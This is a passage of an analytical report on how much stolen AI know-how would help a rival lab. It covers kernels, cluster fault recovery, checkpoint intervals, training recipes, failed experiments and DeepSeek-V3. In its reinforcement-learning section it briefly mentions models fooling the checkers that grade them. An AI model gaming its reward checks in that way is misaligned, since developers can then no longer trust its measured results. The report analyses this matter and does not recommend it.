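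For inference, the gap with CUDA has narrowed considerably. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA ran them well on the first day, but V4 worked immediately on both CUDA and Huawei's CANN. Huawei had the advantage of working closely with DeepSeek before the V4 release, the South China Morning Post reports. For training, a Chinese developer can now complete a very large run on Ascends, which was in doubt in 2025, but it still needs more engineers and far more chips than it would with Nvidia. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) shows that software alone can still recover some of the difference. Huawei's optimisations raised MFU by 35% in relative terms, comparable to going from 20% to 27%.

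DeepSeek's next model will be a harder test, because the company plans to use the newer chips as its main training hardware, as Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel and communication tools, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028 or even 2027. On 1 December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), so rivals can now download know-how they would previously have had to steal.

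### Stolen source code and a different chip

A compiler has a general part, which collects the graph and merges operations, and a part that produces instructions for a particular chip. The general part has little value as a secret, because XLA, PyTorch and Triton (a language for writing kernels) are all open source. Triton also works on Ascend chips, so a developer can write a kernel for them without knowing much about the hardware.

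The chip-specific part matters more for speed. The Shenzhen team rewrote four Triton kernels in Huawei's own kernel language, which made them run 1.9 to 7.6 times as fast. Most of the biggest gains came from dividing the work differently. The Triton version of one kernel split its job into 4,096 blocks, while the native version used 48 and processed several rows at a time on each core. The right division depends on how many cores the chip has and how much fast memory is beside them. Source code from Nvidia or Google would contain the right divisions for their chips, but Huawei's engineers would have to work out the divisions for Huawei's chips themselves.

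Even a good general idea may not carry over to different hardware. DeepSeek had published a training schedule that overlaps calculation with the traffic between experts. The Shenzhen team considered it for V4-Pro but rejected it because it would have needed more memory than their chips had. It would also have brought little benefit on the Ascend system, where expert traffic was only 14.5% of communication.

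Chipmakers also help customers move away from Nvidia. AMD publishes HIPIFY, a tool that converts CUDA source code into AMD's equivalent. *Alibaba targets Nvidia's dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chip unit open-sourced its software in July to make moving to its chips easier. Huawei and Moore Threads had already open-sourced theirs. A converted program can give the right answers but run slowly, because its original author tuned it for Nvidia's memory and cores. The generic code that AMD's engineers replaced in the first month of V4 was slow for a similar reason.

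Stolen source code is therefore most useful to a rival with the same chips. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia GPUs could run an American developer's CUDA kernels immediately, and might gain a few months if its own were poor. Meituan or Huawei would get ideas and tests to check them with, which would save some engineering time, but they would have to rewrite the kernels before utilisation rose.

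### Kernels that AI writes

AI systems now do some of that rewriting. The Shenzhen team built an agent called AuraKernel, which changes a kernel's code, checks that the output is still correct, measures the speed on real Ascend chips and keeps the change if it helps. It sped up 14 kernels by a factor of 2.06 on average. The largest speedup was 11.9-fold, for a simple kernel that had handled one piece of data at a time and left most of the chip idle.

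The gains were much smaller for V4's sparse attention. Neighbouring tokens select almost the same earlier data, so the agent changed the kernel to load that data once for a group of tokens. This made the most time-consuming kernel, which took 17% of kernel time, 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. That saved only about 3% of kernel time, and a smaller share of the whole training step because communication took half of the step. Kernels that already used all the available memory bandwidth gained a few per cent at most.

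Results on Nvidia's chips are mixed. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote some kernels that beat hand-tuned closed-source libraries. But *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found that agents writing directly in CUDA often failed to beat what PyTorch's compiler produces automatically. Those experiments used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so they probably understate what agents can do now. In *Kernel Forge*, Brodsky, Kashmira and Mars (2026) note that researchers mostly test such agents on isolated kernels with random data, and that developers then have to fit the results back into a real program by hand. AuraKernel's results are more convincing on this point because the team measured its sparse-attention kernels in V4-Pro's actual training.

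If these methods keep improving, kernels will lose value as secrets, since a rival will need less time to write its own. The Shenzhen team also found that giving an agent a fixed collection of known tricks could hold it back on unusual chips, and that the agent did better when it learned from its own measurements. A stolen collection of Nvidia kernels would be that kind of fixed knowledge. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) reports that models can write competitive kernels when they get measurements of where the time goes. Its agent draws on CUTLASS, a library of fast kernels whose source code Nvidia publishes.

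A copy of the strongest model's weights, by contrast, would become more useful to a rival as models get better at writing kernels, because the rival could use the model to write kernels for its own chips. It would still need some of those chips for testing. In one run of 40 attempts on a single kernel, the language model took 21% of the time, and compiling, running and measuring the code took the rest.

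## Cluster orchestration and recovery from failures

Good kernels don't help a rival while its cluster is waiting for a replacement chip. Orchestration software determines how long those waits last, so it has the largest influence on goodput. Several companies have described their orchestration systems in detail, so the value of stealing one depends on what the published accounts leave out.

### What the software does during a run

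Orchestration software first chooses which GPUs will work together. In Meta's largest training network, a message between GPUs in different racks takes at least seven times as long as a message within a rack, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta therefore keeps GPUs that constantly exchange data in the same building.

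Google's scheduler used to need 128 adjacent idle chips before it could start a 128-chip job. Since TPU v4, optical switches have let it join any two free blocks of 64 chips (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). A full system of Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, has 144 of these blocks. Four 2,048-chip jobs use 128 of them, which leaves 16 spares.

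During the run, software monitors for faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. Without these checks, the job would wait about ten minutes for the standard training software to time out.

In some faults, one chip never sends the data the others need, and the job stops without an error message. ByteRobust then compares what every machine is doing. If most have reached the next calculation and a few are stuck in an earlier exchange, the fault is probably among those few. ByteRobust removes the whole group they belong to, often eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because losing six good machines wastes less computing time than leaving 9,600 GPUs idle during a search.

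Slow machines are harder to detect than failed ones. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that about 0.5% of the machines in ByteDance's earlier system ran much slower than the rest and held the others back. Single-GPU tests had found nothing wrong with them.

The hardest faults to find are in chips that run at full speed but give wrong answers, which engineers call silent data corruption. Chips combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can spread through the whole model. Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. In a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, such errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers found the faulty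 machine by working out which server held those weights.

At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues look for such machines by arranging the cluster in a grid. They repeat a small version of the training job on each row and then on each column, and the faulty machine is where the bad row and the bad column cross. They needed this method because Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of these faults. Google has built part of the search into its Ironwood chip, which repeats a random sample of its calculations when its circuits would otherwise be idle. This has exposed defective chips that passed every other test.

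Once the software has found the fault, it stops the job, swaps in a spare machine, reconnects the chips, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps run since that checkpoint was saved. ByteDance keeps four prepared spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Engineers also stop runs to change code or data, which accounted for 17% of the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months. ByteRobust delays changes that aren't urgent until the next failure, which usually comes soon.

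### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating work after a failure. Young published a rule for balancing the two in 1974, and Daly later refined it to include recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013). If failures strike at random, the average failure comes halfway between two saves, so it destroys half an interval of work. The share of time lost is then roughly:

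**Lost share = save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × mean time between failures)**

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, and solving for the interval gives the Young–Daly rule:

**Best interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)**

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Another 47 interruptions were planned.

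If each save held up training for one minute and failures came every 186 minutes on average, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving, repeating lost work and ten-minute restarts would then each take about 5% of the time. Meta reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so its saves or restarts must have been quicker than this. With ten-second saves and the same restart time, the best interval falls to about eight minutes and the total loss to just under 10%, which is consistent with Meta's figure.

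With the best interval between saves, the share of training time lost to saving and repeated work is √(2 × save time ÷ mean time between failures). A company therefore has to cut its save time a hundredfold to cut this loss tenfold. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance's method cut the pause for each save to 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method. At Llama 3's failure rate, this would reduce the loss from 4.8% to 0.2%. ByteDance's GPUs copy their state to ordinary memory on their own machine and on another one when the network is idle, so the software can save after every training step.

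Slow storage makes it harder for smaller operators to save checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes a 504-GPU cluster, found that the storage system reached only 16% of its maximum write speed while saving checkpoints. All the data passed through one shared path, so a faster network alone would not have fixed the problem.

The rule also assumes that operators notice failures quickly. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) shows that when errors take very long to detect, the checkpoint interval should be at least as long as the detection delay. With silent corruption, for example, a checkpoint saved after the error may already contain it, and engineers then have to go back to an older one.

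### From 10,000 chips to 100,000

Published results for clusters of up to about 32,000 chips are now very good. The figures below come from the companies' own accounts, which use slightly different definitions. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) explains that Google, for example, separates the time a job waits for chips from the time it wastes after getting them. Most published figures cover only the second.

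| Operator and run | Published | Chips | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | Not disclosed | 97%, up from 85% |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 2024 | Over 10,000 | Over 90% |
| Alibaba, before automatic fault detection | 2024 | Thousands | About 70% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | About 16,000 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, ByteRobust | 2025 | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
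| Meta, recurring job | 2026 | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every chip | 2026 | About 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, restarting one part | 2026 | About 98,000 | 80% |

The drop at 100,000 chips occurs because failures become more frequent and each restart takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes. Restarts take longer partly because the chips need about 200 seconds to set up their connections on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. A full restart takes ten minutes, which leaves eight of every 18 minutes for training.

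To shorten the stalls that failures cause, Meta divided the cluster into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. Each replica trains on its own share of the data, and the replicas pool their results after every step. When a GPU fails, its replica restarts while the others keep training. The returning replica copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes nothing in its first step, after which all the replicas match again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the finished model, but tested that on only 256 GPUs.

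A failure every 18 minutes is more frequent than we would expect from Meta's smaller cluster, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would fail about every 50 minutes. Full restarts would then leave about 80% of the time for training, as much as the new method achieved at the higher failure rate. The larger cluster's rate was nearly three times that of the smaller one, perhaps because it was newer or because its network connected several buildings. Making machines more reliable can therefore help as much as better recovery software.

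By the months-saved formula, raising goodput from 44% to 80% saves more than two and a half months for a rival whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and six and a half months for one with a fixed stock of chips. On a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3, raising goodput from 90% to 97% saves the fast-growing rival about ten days.

A rival with weaker chips needs more of them for the same computing power, so it runs into the problems of large clusters earlier. For 8-bit work, a Chinese developer would need about 64,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to match 32,000 of Nvidia's H100s. If each Ascend chip failed as often as an H100, the Huawei cluster would break down twice as often. Good recovery software would then be worth more to that developer than to an American company with the same computing power.

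### What anyone can read or download

ByteDance has published more about running large clusters than most companies. The MegaScale paper explains how the company found slow machines and recovered from more than 100 restarts during a run of several weeks. Wan and colleagues give more detail, including tables of incident types, the procedure for testing machines in a grid, and the rule for choosing the number of spares. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) extends this work to models that handle more than text.

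*Enhancing Large-Scale AI Training Efficiency* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes Alibaba's fault detection. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company's system keeps training without a failed group of chips, at about 97% of normal speed, and loses tens of seconds per interruption instead of ten minutes or more. That report made the idea behind Meta's replicas public seven months before Salpekar and colleagues published their version.

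DeepSeek described its cluster of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) and offered the design as a reference for other builders. The company says the design halved construction costs. In 2025, it released the source code of the cluster's file system, 3FS.

General-purpose schedulers are also free. The two common choices are Kubernetes, which came out of Google, and Slurm, an open-source program that many supercomputing centres use to queue jobs and assign them to machines. A scheduler like Slurm doesn't provide everything a long training run needs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights on a new cluster, where the team had to queue a new job by hand every time a fault stopped the run.

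### Borg and Kubernetes

Google built Borg, its internal cluster manager, around 2003. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how it runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Borg packs jobs tightly so that Google needs fewer machines, and it restarts jobs when something breaks.

Google kept Borg quiet for about a decade. In 2013 a small group of engineers proposed an open-source version. McLuckie (2016) recalls in *From Google to the world* that the reaction was incredulous, because Borg was "one of our most important competitive advantages" and the company didn't discuss it in public. Google released Kubernetes in the summer of 2014 and a detailed paper on Borg in April 2015, according to The Next Platform (2016).

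Google had good reasons to give the design away. Outside developers had taken up Docker, a tool for packaging programs into containers, and needed a way to manage containers on many machines. Tim Hockin, a Google engineer, told SiliconANGLE that his team had warned the company's leaders that this was "going to happen with us or without us". Google was also building a cloud business, and a shared standard would help customers move their programs onto its machines. IBM's *The history of Kubernetes* cites an industry count in which 71% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use Kubernetes as their main tool for managing containers.

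Google didn't release Borg's code. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, a paper by Google engineers, describes how Borg grew into a varied collection of tools from many teams, tied to other internal services. A thief who took the code would therefore have had a hard time running it outside Google. Google kept Borg as its main system because of its scale, features and robustness, but its engineers also built Kubernetes from scratch, with a cleaner design, and published a list of mistakes to avoid. Kubernetes gave everybody a system that was easier to use than Borg.

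The Kubernetes precedent is only a partial guide to AI training. Kubernetes began as a general tool for applications such as websites, many of which are hardly affected when one machine fails. In a training job, thousands of chips depend on one another and carry weeks of progress. *From Detection to Recovery* concludes that such jobs need an extra layer to track checkpoints and resume from them.

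ByteDance built that layer on Kubernetes. The layer's main components total roughly 40,000 lines of code, which isn't much for a well-funded team, especially one with AI agents. But the system also uses ByteDance's own scheduler and record-keeping software, so an outsider with the full code would still have to rebuild some parts.

### Whether a well-funded team can learn this alone

Orchestration may be a standard engineering problem that any team with money and competent staff will solve, or it may require experience with failures at very large scale, which a team can't get from reading a paper. Google's release of Kubernetes doesn't settle the question, because AI training at this scale came later. Better evidence comes from teams that met similar failures with different amounts of experience.

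One of Alibaba's jobs, on 4,096 GPUs in a newly built cluster, crashed 40 times in a month, or about 2.6 times a day for every 1,000 servers. The rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job was close to that, at 2.3. Yet Alibaba lost around 30% of its time overall to errors, while Meta lost 3 to 5%. If Alibaba's overall figure applied to this job, it lost more than five hours per crash, compared with five to eight minutes at Meta. The machines were about equally reliable, so the difference came from how quickly each company found the fault and restarted.

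Alibaba then closed most of that gap without anyone else's secrets. Dong and colleagues explain that finding a faulty machine by hand could take hours or days because most faults produced the same vague error message. Their software cut most of the lost time by comparing the timing of the chips' exchanges, removing the suspect machine and leaving the full investigation for later. Going from 70% to 97% would save a rival that grows 15-fold a year about a month and a half.

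ByteDance's figures also support the first view. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing the suspect machine, retrying, or undoing a recent code change fixed nearly two-thirds of the failures. Only about 1% needed the grid test. At Meta, only three of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant human help.

Experience matters in the rare cases. During ByteDance's run on more than 10,000 GPUs, training gradually slowed although the chips calculated as fast as before. The engineers eventually found that some code segments, such as the routine that clears unused memory, ran at irregular moments on different machines, so the chips drifted out of step. Anyone who reads the MegaScale paper can now check for that problem. But new hardware brings new problems, so a stolen list of known faults would soon have gaps. Faults in the devices that plug into Meta's servers were negligible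 in one version of its training system and caused 18% of interruptions in the next, partly because of a bug in the storage drives' built-in software.

DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips is the strongest evidence that experience with one kind of chip doesn't always carry over to another. DeepSeek operated 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and had written its own software for handling faults, yet instability was one of the reported reasons for the failure. Meituan, which later succeeded, had spent years working with Chinese chips. American secrets about Nvidia clusters would probably have helped either company less than those years helped Meituan.

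At the largest sizes, even experienced companies have to relearn part of the job. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4. A rare bug in a basic addition function also silently gave wrong results and took extensive debugging to find. Afterwards, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people. This suggests that much of what its staff learned had gone into the code, where a thief could get it.

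A company can gain some of this experience without a large GPU cluster. Meta's engineers simulated a 100,000-GPU job on CPUs before the GPUs were available. The step in which replicas agree on which of them are still healthy took nine seconds, and the engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds. The step later took the same time on the real cluster. The method can't find faults in the GPUs or the code that runs on them, but any company with enough ordinary servers can use it.

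A rival with up to about 30,000 chips can learn most of what it needs from publications and a few months of its own failures. Stolen software would help it most during its first large run, before it has had those failures. A rival that moves straight to 100,000 chips would gain much more from stolen software, particularly if it uses the same chips and network as the company it copies from. Google's methods rely on optical switches that, as far as Jouppi and colleagues know, no other AI accelerator system has, so a rival with ordinary switches would get less from Google's code than from Meta's. For faults that nobody has seen before, hiring engineers who have traced new faults on the same hardware would help a rival more than stealing software.

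## Training recipes and the experience behind them

Even a cluster that almost never stops can spend months training a badly designed model. The training recipe determines algorithmic efficiency, the one term in the formula for effective compute that has no known upper limit. Companies publish some of the settings that worked. The people who ran the training also know how they chose those settings, what they tried first and what they saw when a run went wrong.

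### What a team learns from its runs

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Teams vary details such as normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers within a safe range, and the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested such choices by changing them one at a time in small transformers. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Normalisation and the optimiser mattered most, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

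The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older design to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. By the formula for months saved, the combined changes save two-thirds as many months as predicted. A rival that steals several tricks should expect to save fewer months than the total for each trick on its own.

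Nobody can afford to try many settings at full size, so teams train a series of small models and extrapolate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling rule that researchers at DeepMind, now part of Google, published in 2022:

**L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Engineers estimate the other constants from small runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a team with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a bigger model and more text. If α and β are equal, the team should increase N and D in the same proportion, so with 100 times the computation it should use ten times the weights and ten times the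 text.

OpenAI had published a different rule in 2020, under which the same team would have used about 29 times the weights and only 3.5 times the text. OpenAI's researchers had misjudged the constants, partly because their test models were small. Ho and colleagues calculate that, for models as large as the frontier models of the time, the corrected rule needs a half to a quarter of the computation to reach a given loss. The correction can be stated in one sentence, and a company that had found it first and kept it secret would have had a large advantage.

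Companies have since moved away from the published rule. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than the rule recommends for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The right balance between model size and data depends on how heavily a company expects to use its model, so an outsider can't look it up.

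Patel and Han also tested how much data preparation matters by training small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, so a thief could use stolen filtering methods with its own network design.

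Their largest runs used ten billion billion calculations, less than a millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and Patel and Han doubt that the result holds at that size. A small model has limited capacity and needs clean text, while a large one can absorb a lot of low-quality text. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was making large runs workable, since training at scale can become unstable or run out of memory.

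After pre-training, developers improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

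Reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the computing it uses. In pre-training, each token gives the model up to 17 bits to learn from, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of 100,000. On a task that a computer can check, the model may write thousands or even millions of tokens and then get at most one bit, right or wrong, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Each result carries a full bit if the model succeeds half the time, but an average of only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A team that already knows which tasks suit a model at each stage, and which checkers the model can fool, avoids a great deal of wasted computing.

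Diagnosing a failing training run is the hardest skill to write down. A rising loss can come from a faulty chip, a bad batch of text or a learning rate that is too high, and thousands of chips keep running while the engineers decide. Meta published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it trained between November 2021 and early January 2022. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss shot up, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, much as Nvidia's engineers did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. This remedy is common knowledge, but engineers still have to judge when to use it.

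### The value of failed ideas

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. About $500 million of that went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI concludes that if most of the spending is exploration, a competitor that learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the cost.

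The estimate covers one company in one year, and the saving would be less than tenfold. Epoch AI doesn't count "derisking runs", the trial runs a company makes before a big one, as final runs. A rival with a stolen recipe would still need some of these trial runs because its machines are different. Some of the research also serves later models.

An invented example shows where the rest of the money goes. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas in small runs that each cost 1% of a final run. It then tries the ten most promising in larger runs that each cost 20% of a final run, and three work. The search costs as much as three final runs, with about 0.6 of a run spent on the three successes and about 2.4 on the 97 failures.

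A rival that only wants to copy the model needs just the three successes, and knowing them saves it the whole search. But successes tend to become public, because engineers publish papers about them and an open-weight release reveals the network's design. Few companies publish what didn't work. Once the rival has the three successes, it will look for more, and its researchers will think of many ideas the leader has already rejected. If it would otherwise have tested 60 of the 97 failed ideas, the list of failures saves it about one and a half final runs.

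A list of failures can also mislead. In an example with made-up numbers from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using a mixture-of-experts model makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A team that tested the method only in the small run might have rejected it. The list is therefore most useful if it records each test's size and hardware.

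### How fast the recipes improve

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly on Wikipedia articles and a standard set of newspaper text. They fitted the scaling rule to these results, adding a yearly improvement so that each weight and each token contributes more over time. They found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. The earlier estimates of months saved use the threefold yearly gain that comes from this result.

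The 95% confidence interval for how long algorithms take to double in efficiency runs from about five to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If computing power grows fivefold a year, stealing one year of algorithmic progress would save a rival between 3.2 and 6.1 months, compared with 4.9 months at a threefold gain. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the methods that made o3 so much better than GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in computing power contributed more to performance than better algorithms did over the period.

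Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual ideas behind this progress. An estimate based on the work of Ho and colleagues puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold in small runs. They therefore compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design, at different sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the computation to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to 2017 budgets gave the transformer a 77-fold advantage.

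At 2023 budgets they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to early transformers contributed 352-fold and the corrected scaling rule 3.7-fold, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for frontier-sized runs depend heavily on extrapolation.

If these findings are roughly right, the two biggest improvements of the period were ideas that their inventors published. The findings also suggest that a stolen method is worth less to a rival with fewer chips. Davidson illustrates this with a company that trains a model in 2026 on three times the computing power of its 2025 model. The 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new size but 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 size, so a rival still working at the smaller size would gain less.

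*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If so, a company short of chips could find methods that suit its own budget, and an American recipe might not be its best option.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its pre-training progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but argues that shared safety measures matter more.

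The record uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Engineers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text.

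*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose between, fell by 2% a year and then by 14% a year. Weights & Biases reports that even a slight improvement in loss can change a model's later behaviour a great deal.

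A chart in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A thief who took the pre-training recipe in 2024 would therefore have missed most of the coming gains. The recipe could still have made the thief's training cheaper, but the chart doesn't show training costs.

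The sudden improvement in 2026 may have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March in similar terms. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation. Until OpenAI publishes that, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from know-how rather than chips.

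If gw is right, OpenAI's pre-training recipe from spring 2026 was unusually valuable to steal, since it contained about two years of ideas that no earlier model had used. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises a related problem with Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree to limits on pre-training loss. Companies that stopped at a limit would still discover better methods, and a rival outside the agreement could steal the methods they hadn't used.

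Loss measures only part of what a training recipe achieves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December and called loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress in open models loss misses. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose about half as fast as at the open frontier. So about half the progress may come from methods applied after pre-training, although the range is 35% to 75% and closed models may differ.

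### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with an unusually detailed technical report. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which became widely known as the cost of the model.

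DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. If DeepSeek had divided its computing budget as OpenAI did in 2024, its research computing would have cost about $56 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on GPUs in its history, though for many purposes besides V3.

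The final run was still very cheap. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million GPU-hours on faster H100s, eleven times as many as V3's final run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that this was normal progress. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that costs were falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat weaker than the best American models. As a competitor, Amodei had an interest in making this argument, but it agrees with the rates of progress that researchers have measured.

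Most of V3's ingredients came from published research, and DeepSeek added several of its own.

| Ingredient | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets the model compare each token with others | Google, 2017 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only some of the weights for each token | Published research, with DeepSeek's refinements |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict more than one token ahead | Meta researchers, 2024 |
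| Training mostly in 8-bit numbers | Speeds up calculation and saves memory | Published research, which DeepSeek adapted for a very large run |
| Multi-head latent attention | Shrinks the data the model stores about earlier tokens | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Custom communication code | Works around the H800's slow links | DeepSeek |

Distillation is harder to assess. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on OpenAI models' outputs. Early users noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek later wrote that its pre-training text came from web pages, many of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not included those answers deliberately. ChatGPT's answers are common on the web, so V3 could have picked up the name from web pages or from deliberate distillation.

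Distillation can't have supplied most of V3's pre-training text. GPT-4o output cost $10 per million tokens at the time, so buying 14.8 trillion tokens would have cost $148 million, far more than the training run. Distillation could easily have helped with post-training, since a billion tokens of worked examples would have cost only $10,000. V3's low training cost therefore came from published methods and DeepSeek's own engineering, while distillation may account for some of its quality as an assistant.

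Other companies soon benefited from the report. In July 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published its recipe, its competitor Moonshot released the first Kimi K2 model. K2 has a trillion weights, more than V3, and a similar design, with more experts and DeepSeek's form of attention.

### People who change companies

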